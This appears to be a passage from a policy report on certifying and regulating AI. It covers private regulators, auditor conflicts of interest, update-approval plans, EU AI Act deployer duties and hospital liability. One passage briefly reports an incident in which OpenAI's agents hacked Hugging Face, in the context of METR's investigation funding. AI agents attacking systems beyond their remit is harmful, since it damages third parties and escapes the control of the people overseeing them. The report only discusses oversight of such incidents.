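The point about unknown harms is the most serious, but it supports more than one conclusion. If nobody can estimate the risk of a disaster, neither a regulator nor the developer that wants to release the model has a sound basis for declaring it safe, yet someone still has to decide whether to release it. A public authority has less to gain from a hasty release, but it may also refuse a useful model for years because no experiment can satisfy it.

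The two sides are closer than they first appear. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. *Certified Safe* calls for some of the same work before an approval system begins, including better tests and a clear statement of what makes a model ready for release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that experts still find it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to measure. A licence based on unreliable tests could reassure people without protecting them. This is a strong reason to keep the requirements modest at first, but a weaker reason to deny the government any power to stop a release, because some test results will be clearly alarming.

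### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a third approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.) They think governments lack the expertise to write good technical rules for AI, but that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. The government would instead set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

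Suppose, for example, that the government allows robotaxis no more than one injury crash per million miles. One private regulator requires its clients to fit extra sensors, while another requires its clients' cars to drive more slowly in rain. Both regulators have a reason to find cheap methods that work, because developers can switch between them. If the second regulator's clients have two injury crashes per million miles, the government can withdraw its licence, and its clients must find another regulator.

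The first version of California's SB 813 resembled this plan, except that developers would have joined voluntarily, in return for the liability shield. According to the bill's history on CalMatters, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time if they had an acceptable plan for reducing risk, and those bodies would have certified AI products and withdrawn certificates from unsafe ones. The final law kept the state's role in choosing the private bodies but dropped the certificates and the liability shield.

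Developers may choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results and withdrawing regulators' licences. That is plausible for robotaxis, whose injury rate becomes clear after a few million miles, but much less so for catastrophes. If a regulator has three clients and none of them causes a disaster in five years, the government has 15 company-years of evidence. By the same calculation as for any clean record, the risk could still be as high as 18% a year for each company. Ruling out a 2% risk would take almost 50 years with three clients, and by then the regulator's methods would be irrelevant.

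So competition between private regulators suits harms that are frequent enough to count. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which would take much of the expertise it was using them to supply. Amodei's proposal combines testing by private experts with an approval system that could still stop a release. If officials examined the evidence behind a tester's report and not just its conclusion, a mistake by the tester would not be enough to put a dangerous model on the market.

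## Who pays the certifier, and whether the check is independent

A company usually chooses and pays the private certifier that examines it. A certifier that refuses a certificate may lose the client, while one that grants an undeserved certificate keeps its fee and leaves other people with the risk. Certification can still work if the certifier stands to lose something worth more than one client.

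### Reputation as a deposit

In her work on AI certifiers, Langenbucher reviews the theory of "gatekeepers" that the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out in a 1986 article. A gatekeeper is a private party that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by declining to sign false accounts. A gatekeeper usually gains less from misconduct than its client does and has more to lose, because many other clients pay for a signature that outsiders trust.

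Suppose a certifier makes $4 million a year from 40 equal clients, and one of them demands an undeserved certificate. Refusing costs the certifier $100,000 a year. Agreeing puts the whole $4 million at risk, since every client may leave if the truth comes out. The certifier does better to refuse if

chance of exposure > this client's share of the certifier's profit

A 3% chance of exposure is enough to keep a certifier with 40 clients honest, but the chance has to be above 50% if one client supplies half the certifier's profit.

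Langenbucher lists several conditions under which reputation fails to discipline a gatekeeper. Bad work is unlikely to be exposed if outsiders can't recognize it. A hospital could use stroke software for years without noticing that it misses more clots than the certificate implies, and a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe might never face a real test. A gatekeeper may also sell consulting to the companies it audits, so losing a client costs it much more than the audit fee. Reputation also matters less to a firm that expects to close soon, and less to everyone during a boom, when buyers ask fewer questions.

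Even a small client can compromise a large auditing firm, because the people who handle that client's account may depend on it more than the firm does. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. That was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the formula above Andersen should have found it easy to refuse Enron. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after Enron's accounts turned out to be false.

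A further problem with AI certification, according to Langenbucher, is that many of the new auditors are start-ups with no reputation to lose. She argues that such a firm may rationally give overly positive certificates to win business. A start-up with one client gets all its profit from that client, so refusing an undeserved certificate is never profitable, however likely exposure is. She concedes that other start-ups will work hard to build a good name. This is profitable only if buyers can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, which is difficult while experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. Established accounting and law firms have reputations, but they often also have consulting work to protect.

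Langenbucher proposes accreditation and independence rules for AI certifiers, modelled on those for EU notified bodies, rather than relying on strict liability to discipline them. Each client would also have a committee, similar to a board's audit committee, to oversee the certifier's work. These measures would keep out incompetent firms and the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the client would still pay the certifier, and an experiment in India suggests that this matters a great deal.

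### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost them roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

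Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233, chosen by lottery, had a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
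- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

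Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new one, the figure was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the strongest reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

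Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more can still invent readings if nobody re-checks their work, and even with re-checks they have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned at random.

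### From smoke to software

An AI auditor whose client can replace it faces the same temptation as the Gujarat auditors did. In both cases, prices below the cost of a proper audit are a warning sign. If properly testing a hiring tool costs $50,000 and auditors are charging $20,000, a buyer should ask which tests they are leaving out.

Gujarat's re-checks are harder to copy for AI. There, the auditor and the re-checker measured the same pollutants with the same methods and compared the results with a legal limit. Two AI auditors may each choose their own tests, as verifiers in California can, so a mismatch would not show that either had lied. A regulator that wants useful re-checks has to specify at least part of the test in advance. AI models are easier to re-check in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it submitted and a second auditor can test that copy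 months later, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

An honest report also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. In California, an auditor of internal controls only has to report to the company it audited. Paying that auditor from a pool might make the report more accurate without making anyone safer.

The new system in Gujarat did not increase participation either. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants in it submitted no audit, about the same share as under the old system. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule covered them. New York City has had a much bigger version of this problem.

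### Local Law 144

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the law's final rules took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio", the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. The recruitment tool in the earlier example, which shortlists women at 80% of the men's rate, has a ratio of 0.80. The law does not set a minimum, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool.

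According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in an organisation that did. But the employer or the tool's vendor can choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, criticised the city's proposal for not explaining how auditors would be selected or vetted. They argue that, ideally, companies should neither choose nor pay their own auditors. They also describe an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, in which the company helped to frame the questions.

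A lenient auditor can choose data that makes a tool look fairer. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let auditors construct the test data in several ways, which can produce very different results. For example, a tool might shortlist 30% of both men and women at one employer, but 30% of men and 18% of women at another. The ratios of women's to men's rates are then 1.0 and 0.6. If the two employers have equal numbers of applicants, an auditor who pools their data will report 0.8, which would falsely reassure women applying to the second employer.

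*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's definition, perhaps because a manager makes the final choice. The law leaves that judgement largely to the employer, and an employer whose tool scores badly has an obvious reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply. The published audits therefore probably give too favourable a picture of the tools in use.

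The city's consumer and worker protection department is supposed to catch violations. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work over the law's first two years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, but the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had received two complaints. When the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place.

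A complaints system suits this law badly. Applicants often don't know that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter rules on auditors' independence would help less than a simple requirement that every large employer file a signed statement saying whether it uses such a tool and why it thinks the law does or does not apply. The city could then check a random sample of the statements without waiting for a complaint.

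### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

An employer in New York at least hires an outsider, but in American aviation the certifier may be the manufacturer's own employee. The FAA can authorise a company's employees to examine designs and test results on the agency's behalf and to find that they meet FAA rules. The agency delegates this work because it could not hire enough specialists to do it all, and because the employees know the aircraft better than a visiting official would.

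The FAA handed much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, eventually including the safety assessment of MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing at first limited MCAS to small tail movements at high speed. It later let the software move the tail about four times as far, and at low speeds too, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Some of them agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In the version that airlines flew, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened in both the Indonesia crash of October 2018 and the Ethiopia crash of March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

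Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that several of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. The committee also reported that in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

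Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee the manufacturer selects for this role, and it assigns its own safety advisers to them. A manufacturer that interferes with these employees' work faces civil penalties. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave, a check that addresses the four-second mistake.

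Congress left the employees on the manufacturer's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the programme but that opportunities for retaliation remained, for example through decisions about pay. The draft SAFE AI Act would avoid this conflict because the evaluators it would place inside AI companies would work for the government. But an evaluator inside the company could still miss a late design change that nobody mentions, which was the other half of the MCAS problem.

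### Free credits for an investigator

An investigator can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company for other resources. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, investigated an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models.

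METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledges in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR is not immune from conflicting incentives, citing free access to models as an example.

Credits are less corrupting than cash because METR's staff cannot use them for personal expenses, and METR would have no use for most of them without an investigation to run. But an organisation that needs $400,000 of computing for one inquiry will probably need more for the next, and a company embarrassed by the findings can give less next time. The credits also pay only for the donor's own models. METR's inquiry used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, which is a problem if models in that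 family tend to miss the same things. None of this shows that OpenAI influenced the findings, but a company could gain influence over an investigator this way without paying it a fee.

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose score on the test was a selling point. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. The secrecy damaged Epoch AI's credibility more than the funding alone would have.

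*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, disclosure of financial ties, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and its client. These are sensible minimum rules, and most cost little money to adopt. Readers can use them to learn about the auditor's dependence on its client, but the rules mostly leave that dependence in place.

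### Five ways to loosen the tie

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company picking the most lenient certifier | Bribes, and the hope of a job with the company later |
| Pooled fees | A company withholding payment after a bad report | Careless work, if good and bad audits pay the same |
| Re-checks | False reports that nobody would otherwise notice | Mistakes that both testers make |
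| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The company's choice of the next certifier |
| Public funding | Dependence on industry money | Dependence on a government's budget and priorities |

Rotating auditors looks like the weakest option. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors still falsified 29% of the readings. A company that chooses each new auditor can choose another lenient one. Rotation also loses the expertise that, as Raji and colleagues note, auditors gain about a client over time. An AI auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models.

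Random assignment and pooled fees work best together and suit a large market such as hiring software. A city could collect a fee from every employer that uses a tool and assign auditors from an approved list. The pool can also reduce the burden on small companies. Suppose two developers each need a $3 million audit, and one has $500 million in revenue and the other $10 billion. If they contribute in proportion to revenue, the smaller developer pays about $290,000 and the larger one $5.7 million. The larger developer would no doubt object, but the Gujarat experiment does not show how strongly, because the researchers raised the money for its pool themselves.

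Random assignment works less well for frontier developers because there are few of them and few auditors who can examine their models. If only three auditors are qualified, a lottery still stops a developer from choosing its auditor, but each auditor may hope to work for every developer eventually.

The small number of developers makes re-checks both more important and more affordable. If each report has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor that falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check, but an auditor that has only two clients and falsifies both reports has a 36% chance. A regulator would therefore have to re-check most frontier audits, perhaps all of them. Repeating the most important tests for half a dozen companies is expensive but feasible, unlike doing so for every employer in New York.

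Public funding would do the most to remove the company's financial hold over the certifier, and it could pay for computing as well as salaries. The EU has moved some way in this direction. Stan reports that it appointed 60 independent experts in June, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The main difficulty is paying for expertise. Barnes says METR's fundraising limits its hiring, especially given what AI companies now offer, and a government pay scale would make that worse. A levy on developers would avoid most of this problem at no cost to taxpayers if it went to a public body that hired the auditors and bought the computing at market prices.

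## Updates, monitoring and the duties of the organisation using the system

Even a fully independent certifier examines a system at one point in time, but hospitals may use it for years. During that time the developer updates the software, the patients and equipment change, and staff change how they use the system. The approval therefore becomes a less accurate guide to the system over time.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody had altered the program, but it was giving false alerts because Covid had filled the wards with feverish patients who did not have the bacterial infections it was meant to detect. Finlayson and colleagues describe the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and credit the hospital's AI committee with noticing the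 false alerts.

Changes in users are harder to see. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. Without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the decline. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes should check whether they still can.

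### Approving updates in advance

An American developer normally needs a new FDA decision before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. At the median clearance time, a developer that retrained its model twice a year would spend about ten months of the year waiting for decisions.

A predetermined change control plan avoids most of that wait. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, calls for the developer to list the changes it intends to make, describe how it will build and test each one and what results count as a pass, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then release the listed updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan exactly, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress in a note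 for the law firm Ballard Spahr.

A developer's plan for updating a device cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the developer can test. A developer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the agency can seize. The developer should also tell users that the device has an update plan and that updates may alter how it performs.

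In one of the FDA's examples, a developer retrains a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original version's. Using the original as the baseline limits the total loss of sensitivity to that margin, however many updates follow. If each update were compared only with the previous version, sensitivity could fall a little every time, as performance can along a chain of predicates.

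### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the developer did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to Recital 128, replacing the operating system can count as a substantial modification. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, even if only the current deployer will use it.

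CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines how to distinguish routine updates from substantial modifications. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, received support or input for the paper's series from members including Apple and Microsoft. The paper notes that general EU product guidance does not require a developer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. It adds that developers choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment saves effort later, but the certifier must then judge updates that nobody has built yet.

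### One update under both systems

Suppose again that the stroke software finds 95% of clots in the large arteries and 70% in the smaller ones, and raises a false alarm on 5% of scans without a clot. Its developer plans to retrain it on more scans of the smaller arteries. The plan allows release if the retrained version finds more than 70% of clots in the smaller arteries and at least 93% in the large ones, and raises a false alarm on no more than 6% of scans without a clot. The developer must test this version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.

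The retrained program passes, finding 80% of clots in the smaller arteries and 94% in the large ones, with false alarms on 5.5% of scans. At a hospital where 60% of clots are in the smaller arteries, overall sensitivity rises from 80% to about 86%. The table compares this update with three others, assuming the developer put the same plan in both its FDA application and its EU assessment.

| Change | FDA | AI Act |
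|---|---|---|
| The retrained program passes every test | No new application | Not a substantial modification |
| The retrained program raises false alarms on 7% of scans | The plan does not allow release, so probably a new application | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| The program also looks for bleeding in the brain | New application | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |
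| A hospital lowers the alert threshold in the settings menu | No new application if the clearance covered that setting | Unclear unless the initial assessment covered that setting |

In Europe, medical device law may separately require the notified body to approve the update. CERRE treats the case of an employer lowering the cut-off on a recruitment tool as a grey area. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

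Neither system deals well with updates that change how other software behaves. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set the patient's alarm limits on the ward after surgery. Suppose an update to the rating program, made according to plan, cuts the share of patients it rates high-risk from 30% to 20%. A third of the patients who would have been rated high-risk now get looser alarm limits, though nobody has changed the ward program or tested it with the new ratings. The hospital may be the only party that knows the two programs are connected.

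### Early recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, which can mean corrected as well as removed. These devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

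The 43% figure partly reflects how new many of the devices were, since a device cleared a year before the study could not yet have had a later recall. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, show that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. The yearly risk roughly halves after the first year, and again after the third.

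Devices with no publicly reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff looking for faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

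A later paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other features, the paper estimated that one typical kind of device had a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Hardware made more difference, as developers had recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of software-only devices.

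The second study may understate the value of clinical evidence because its model adjusts for problems reported after the device went on sale. If untested devices cause more problems and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the model is meant to estimate. Together, the studies make a link between weak evidence and recalls plausible, but its strength remains uncertain.

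Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the developer supplies confirming data. This would suit devices whose main risk comes early, but a fixed deadline could take a good program away from hospitals because a small developer was slow to finish its study.

### What incident reports miss

Recall figures include only the faults that someone has found. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's adverse-event database and no matching safety notice in 18 European countries. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches.

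The reports that do exist are often too vague to be useful. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another third did not contain enough information to tell whether it did.

American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but they do not have to report malfunctions. They may not report a missed clot, because the software's instructions warn that it misses some clots and the patient's disability looks like the ordinary result of a stroke. Reports also don't show how many scans a program has read, and ten reports are much more worrying after a thousand scans than after a million.

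A hospital can find the blockages its software misses without waiting for anyone to report them. If it treats 200 blockages a year and the software catches 87% of them, the software misses about 26. Staff could identify all of these by comparing patients' final diagnoses with the alert log once a month.

The AI Act will require deployers to report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer and then to the authorities. That should produce more reports, but only of incidents that deployers recognise.

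### Cruise loses its permits

California's treatment of the robotaxi company Cruise shows how quickly regulators can withdraw an approval, and how much regulators depend on the company for the facts. In August 2023 a state commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against the light, and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

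Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection probably interrupted it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, but none of those present described it to the officials.

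On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

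The two federal penalties came to $2 million, a small sum for a company of that size. Losing permission to operate harmed Cruise far more. But an authority can use that power only if it learns what happened, and Cruise might have been harmed much less if it had given an honest account on 3 October. The DMV's second ground gives other companies a strong reason to volunteer the most damaging facts about an incident.

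### What EU law asks of the deployer

Cruise was both developer and deployer, whereas a hospital usually buys its software from someone else. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the AI Act will require of such a buyer. A hospital must:

- follow the developer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
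- monitor the system, and stop using it if there is reason to think that it poses a risk even when used as instructed
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months

Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. These duties take effect at the same time as the developer's. A consultant writing for the privacy association IAPP says deployers often see such matters as the vendor's job and cannot show how they use and monitor their systems.

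Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer then sends the results to the authority.

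The duty to make this assessment applies only to uses on the Act's list. A public hospital that ranks job applicants with AI has to make the assessment, but one that uses stroke software may not have to if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Emergency patient triage is on the list, so lawyers could argue over whether the duty covers software that decides whose scan a radiologist reads first.

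Article 26 does not expressly require a hospital to test the software on its own patients before using it, so a hospital could follow the article and still be negligent.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

A deployer takes over the developer's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy. The deployer must then arrange the conformity assessment and prepare the technical file, which few hospitals know how to do.

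The easiest way for a deployer to become a provider by accident is to change a system's purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chatbot to a program that ranks CVs and becomes the provider of a high-risk system without altering the chatbot. CERRE finds it less clear whether a company also becomes a provider when its personnel staff use its ordinary chatbot to compare candidates. Thousands of employers would become providers without knowing it if this use counted, but excluding it would let employers avoid the rules by having staff do the same task in a chat window. A deployer can reduce the uncertainty by deciding which uses it allows and checking what staff actually do.

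### What hospitals are advised to do

American hospitals have no equivalent of Article 26, but they have had detailed voluntary guidance since September 2025. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI. The two organisations ask each hospital to put named people in charge of AI, protect patients' data and tell patients when AI affects their care. They also ask hospitals to assess risk and bias, monitor how each tool performs, train staff and share reports of safety problems confidentially.

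Confidential reporting encourages staff to admit mistakes that other hospitals can learn from. It is less useful to an injured patient, because US law generally keeps reports made to official patient safety organisations out of court.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Guidance on these checks, like technical standards, can serve in court as evidence of reasonable care.

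### Was the hospital negligent?

Suppose the man whose clot the software missed sues the hospital. The developer's instructions give a sensitivity of 90%. The hospital could have tested the software on 200 old scans that showed blockages. If the software had found 156 of them, the hospital would have known that sensitivity among its own patients was probably between 72% and 83%. Most hospitals make some check of this kind, so this hospital would find it hard to defend making none.

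A hospital that ran the test and then changed nothing would be in a worse legal position than one that never ran it, because it knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing. Courts can remove this incentive by treating the failure to test as careless too.

A hospital's night staffing may matter more than the software's test results. Suppose one radiologist needs six minutes for each scan, and a patient's scan arrives with four ahead of it. She would reach it in 24 minutes. If the software then moves six later scans ahead of it, the patient waits an hour. A hospital that reduced its night staff because it had bought the software would have to explain why it thought that was safe.

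A written rule could have protected the patient. The hospital could require a radiologist to read every scan for suspected stroke within 15 minutes, whether or not the system raises an alert, and let any nurse telephone her to move a patient up the list. But the rule helps the hospital in court only if staff could follow it. If five such scans often arrive together and she needs 30 minutes to read them, the hospital knows she will miss the 15-minute limit.

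If a patient sues, the logs would show when the scan arrived, which version of the software analysed it, what the threshold was and when the radiologist opened it. Without them, the two sides may have to rely on memory. The AI Act's minimum of six months is too short, because patients often have years to sue. The usual limit in England is three years, and a careful hospital would keep the logs at least that long.

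The man could still lose on causation. If no surgeon could have operated before morning, reading the scan earlier might not have saved his arm, and the hospital might then owe him nothing, however badly it had managed the software.

### The moral crumple zone

Before anyone examines the rota or the threshold, people will probably ask why the radiologist did not open the scan sooner. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what the system did.

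One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the plant's operators. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because of a light on the control panel. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also found that Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, seldom checked whether drivers were watching the road, and used software that did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to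 endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, though both she and Uber could be to blame. She failed at her job and should not be excused altogether, but her failure was foreseeable because few people can concentrate for hours on watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber chose a safeguard that depended on her doing so.

An organisation can prevent much of this by testing whether its human check works. A hospital could add to the radiologists' lists 50 old scans with clots that the software misses, marked so that nobody mistakes them for current patients' scans once the test is over. If the radiologists open only 20 of them within 15 minutes, the rule that a physician reads every scan is a weak safeguard, and the hospital needs more staff or a different way of ordering the list.

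It should also record who chose the threshold and who approved the night rota, so that the radiologist is not the only person an investigator can question. Article 26 supports this by requiring the person who oversees a system to have authority and support as well as training. A radiologist with an hour's backlog and no power to call in a colleague lacks both authority and support.

The hospital can still discipline a radiologist who ignores an urgent call, which may matter to some managers who worry that staff will take less care if they expect no blame. It should judge her by what a competent person could have done with the time and information she had, and judge the managers who set those limits by the same standard.

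## What approval does to a developer's liability

The patient can claim against both the hospital and the developer, and the hospital's mistakes do not determine what the developer owes. The developer will probably answer that a public authority examined its program and let hospitals buy it. That answer ends the lawsuit under some laws and barely helps under others. The table lists the rules from most to least protective of the developer.

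| Effect of the approval or certificate | What happens to the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suit barred | The judge dismisses it, even if a jury would have found the product badly designed | Most claims over US devices with premarket approval |
| Safe harbour | The developer wins by showing that it held the certificate, unless an exception applies | Michigan's shield for makers of FDA-approved drugs, from 1996 to 2024 |
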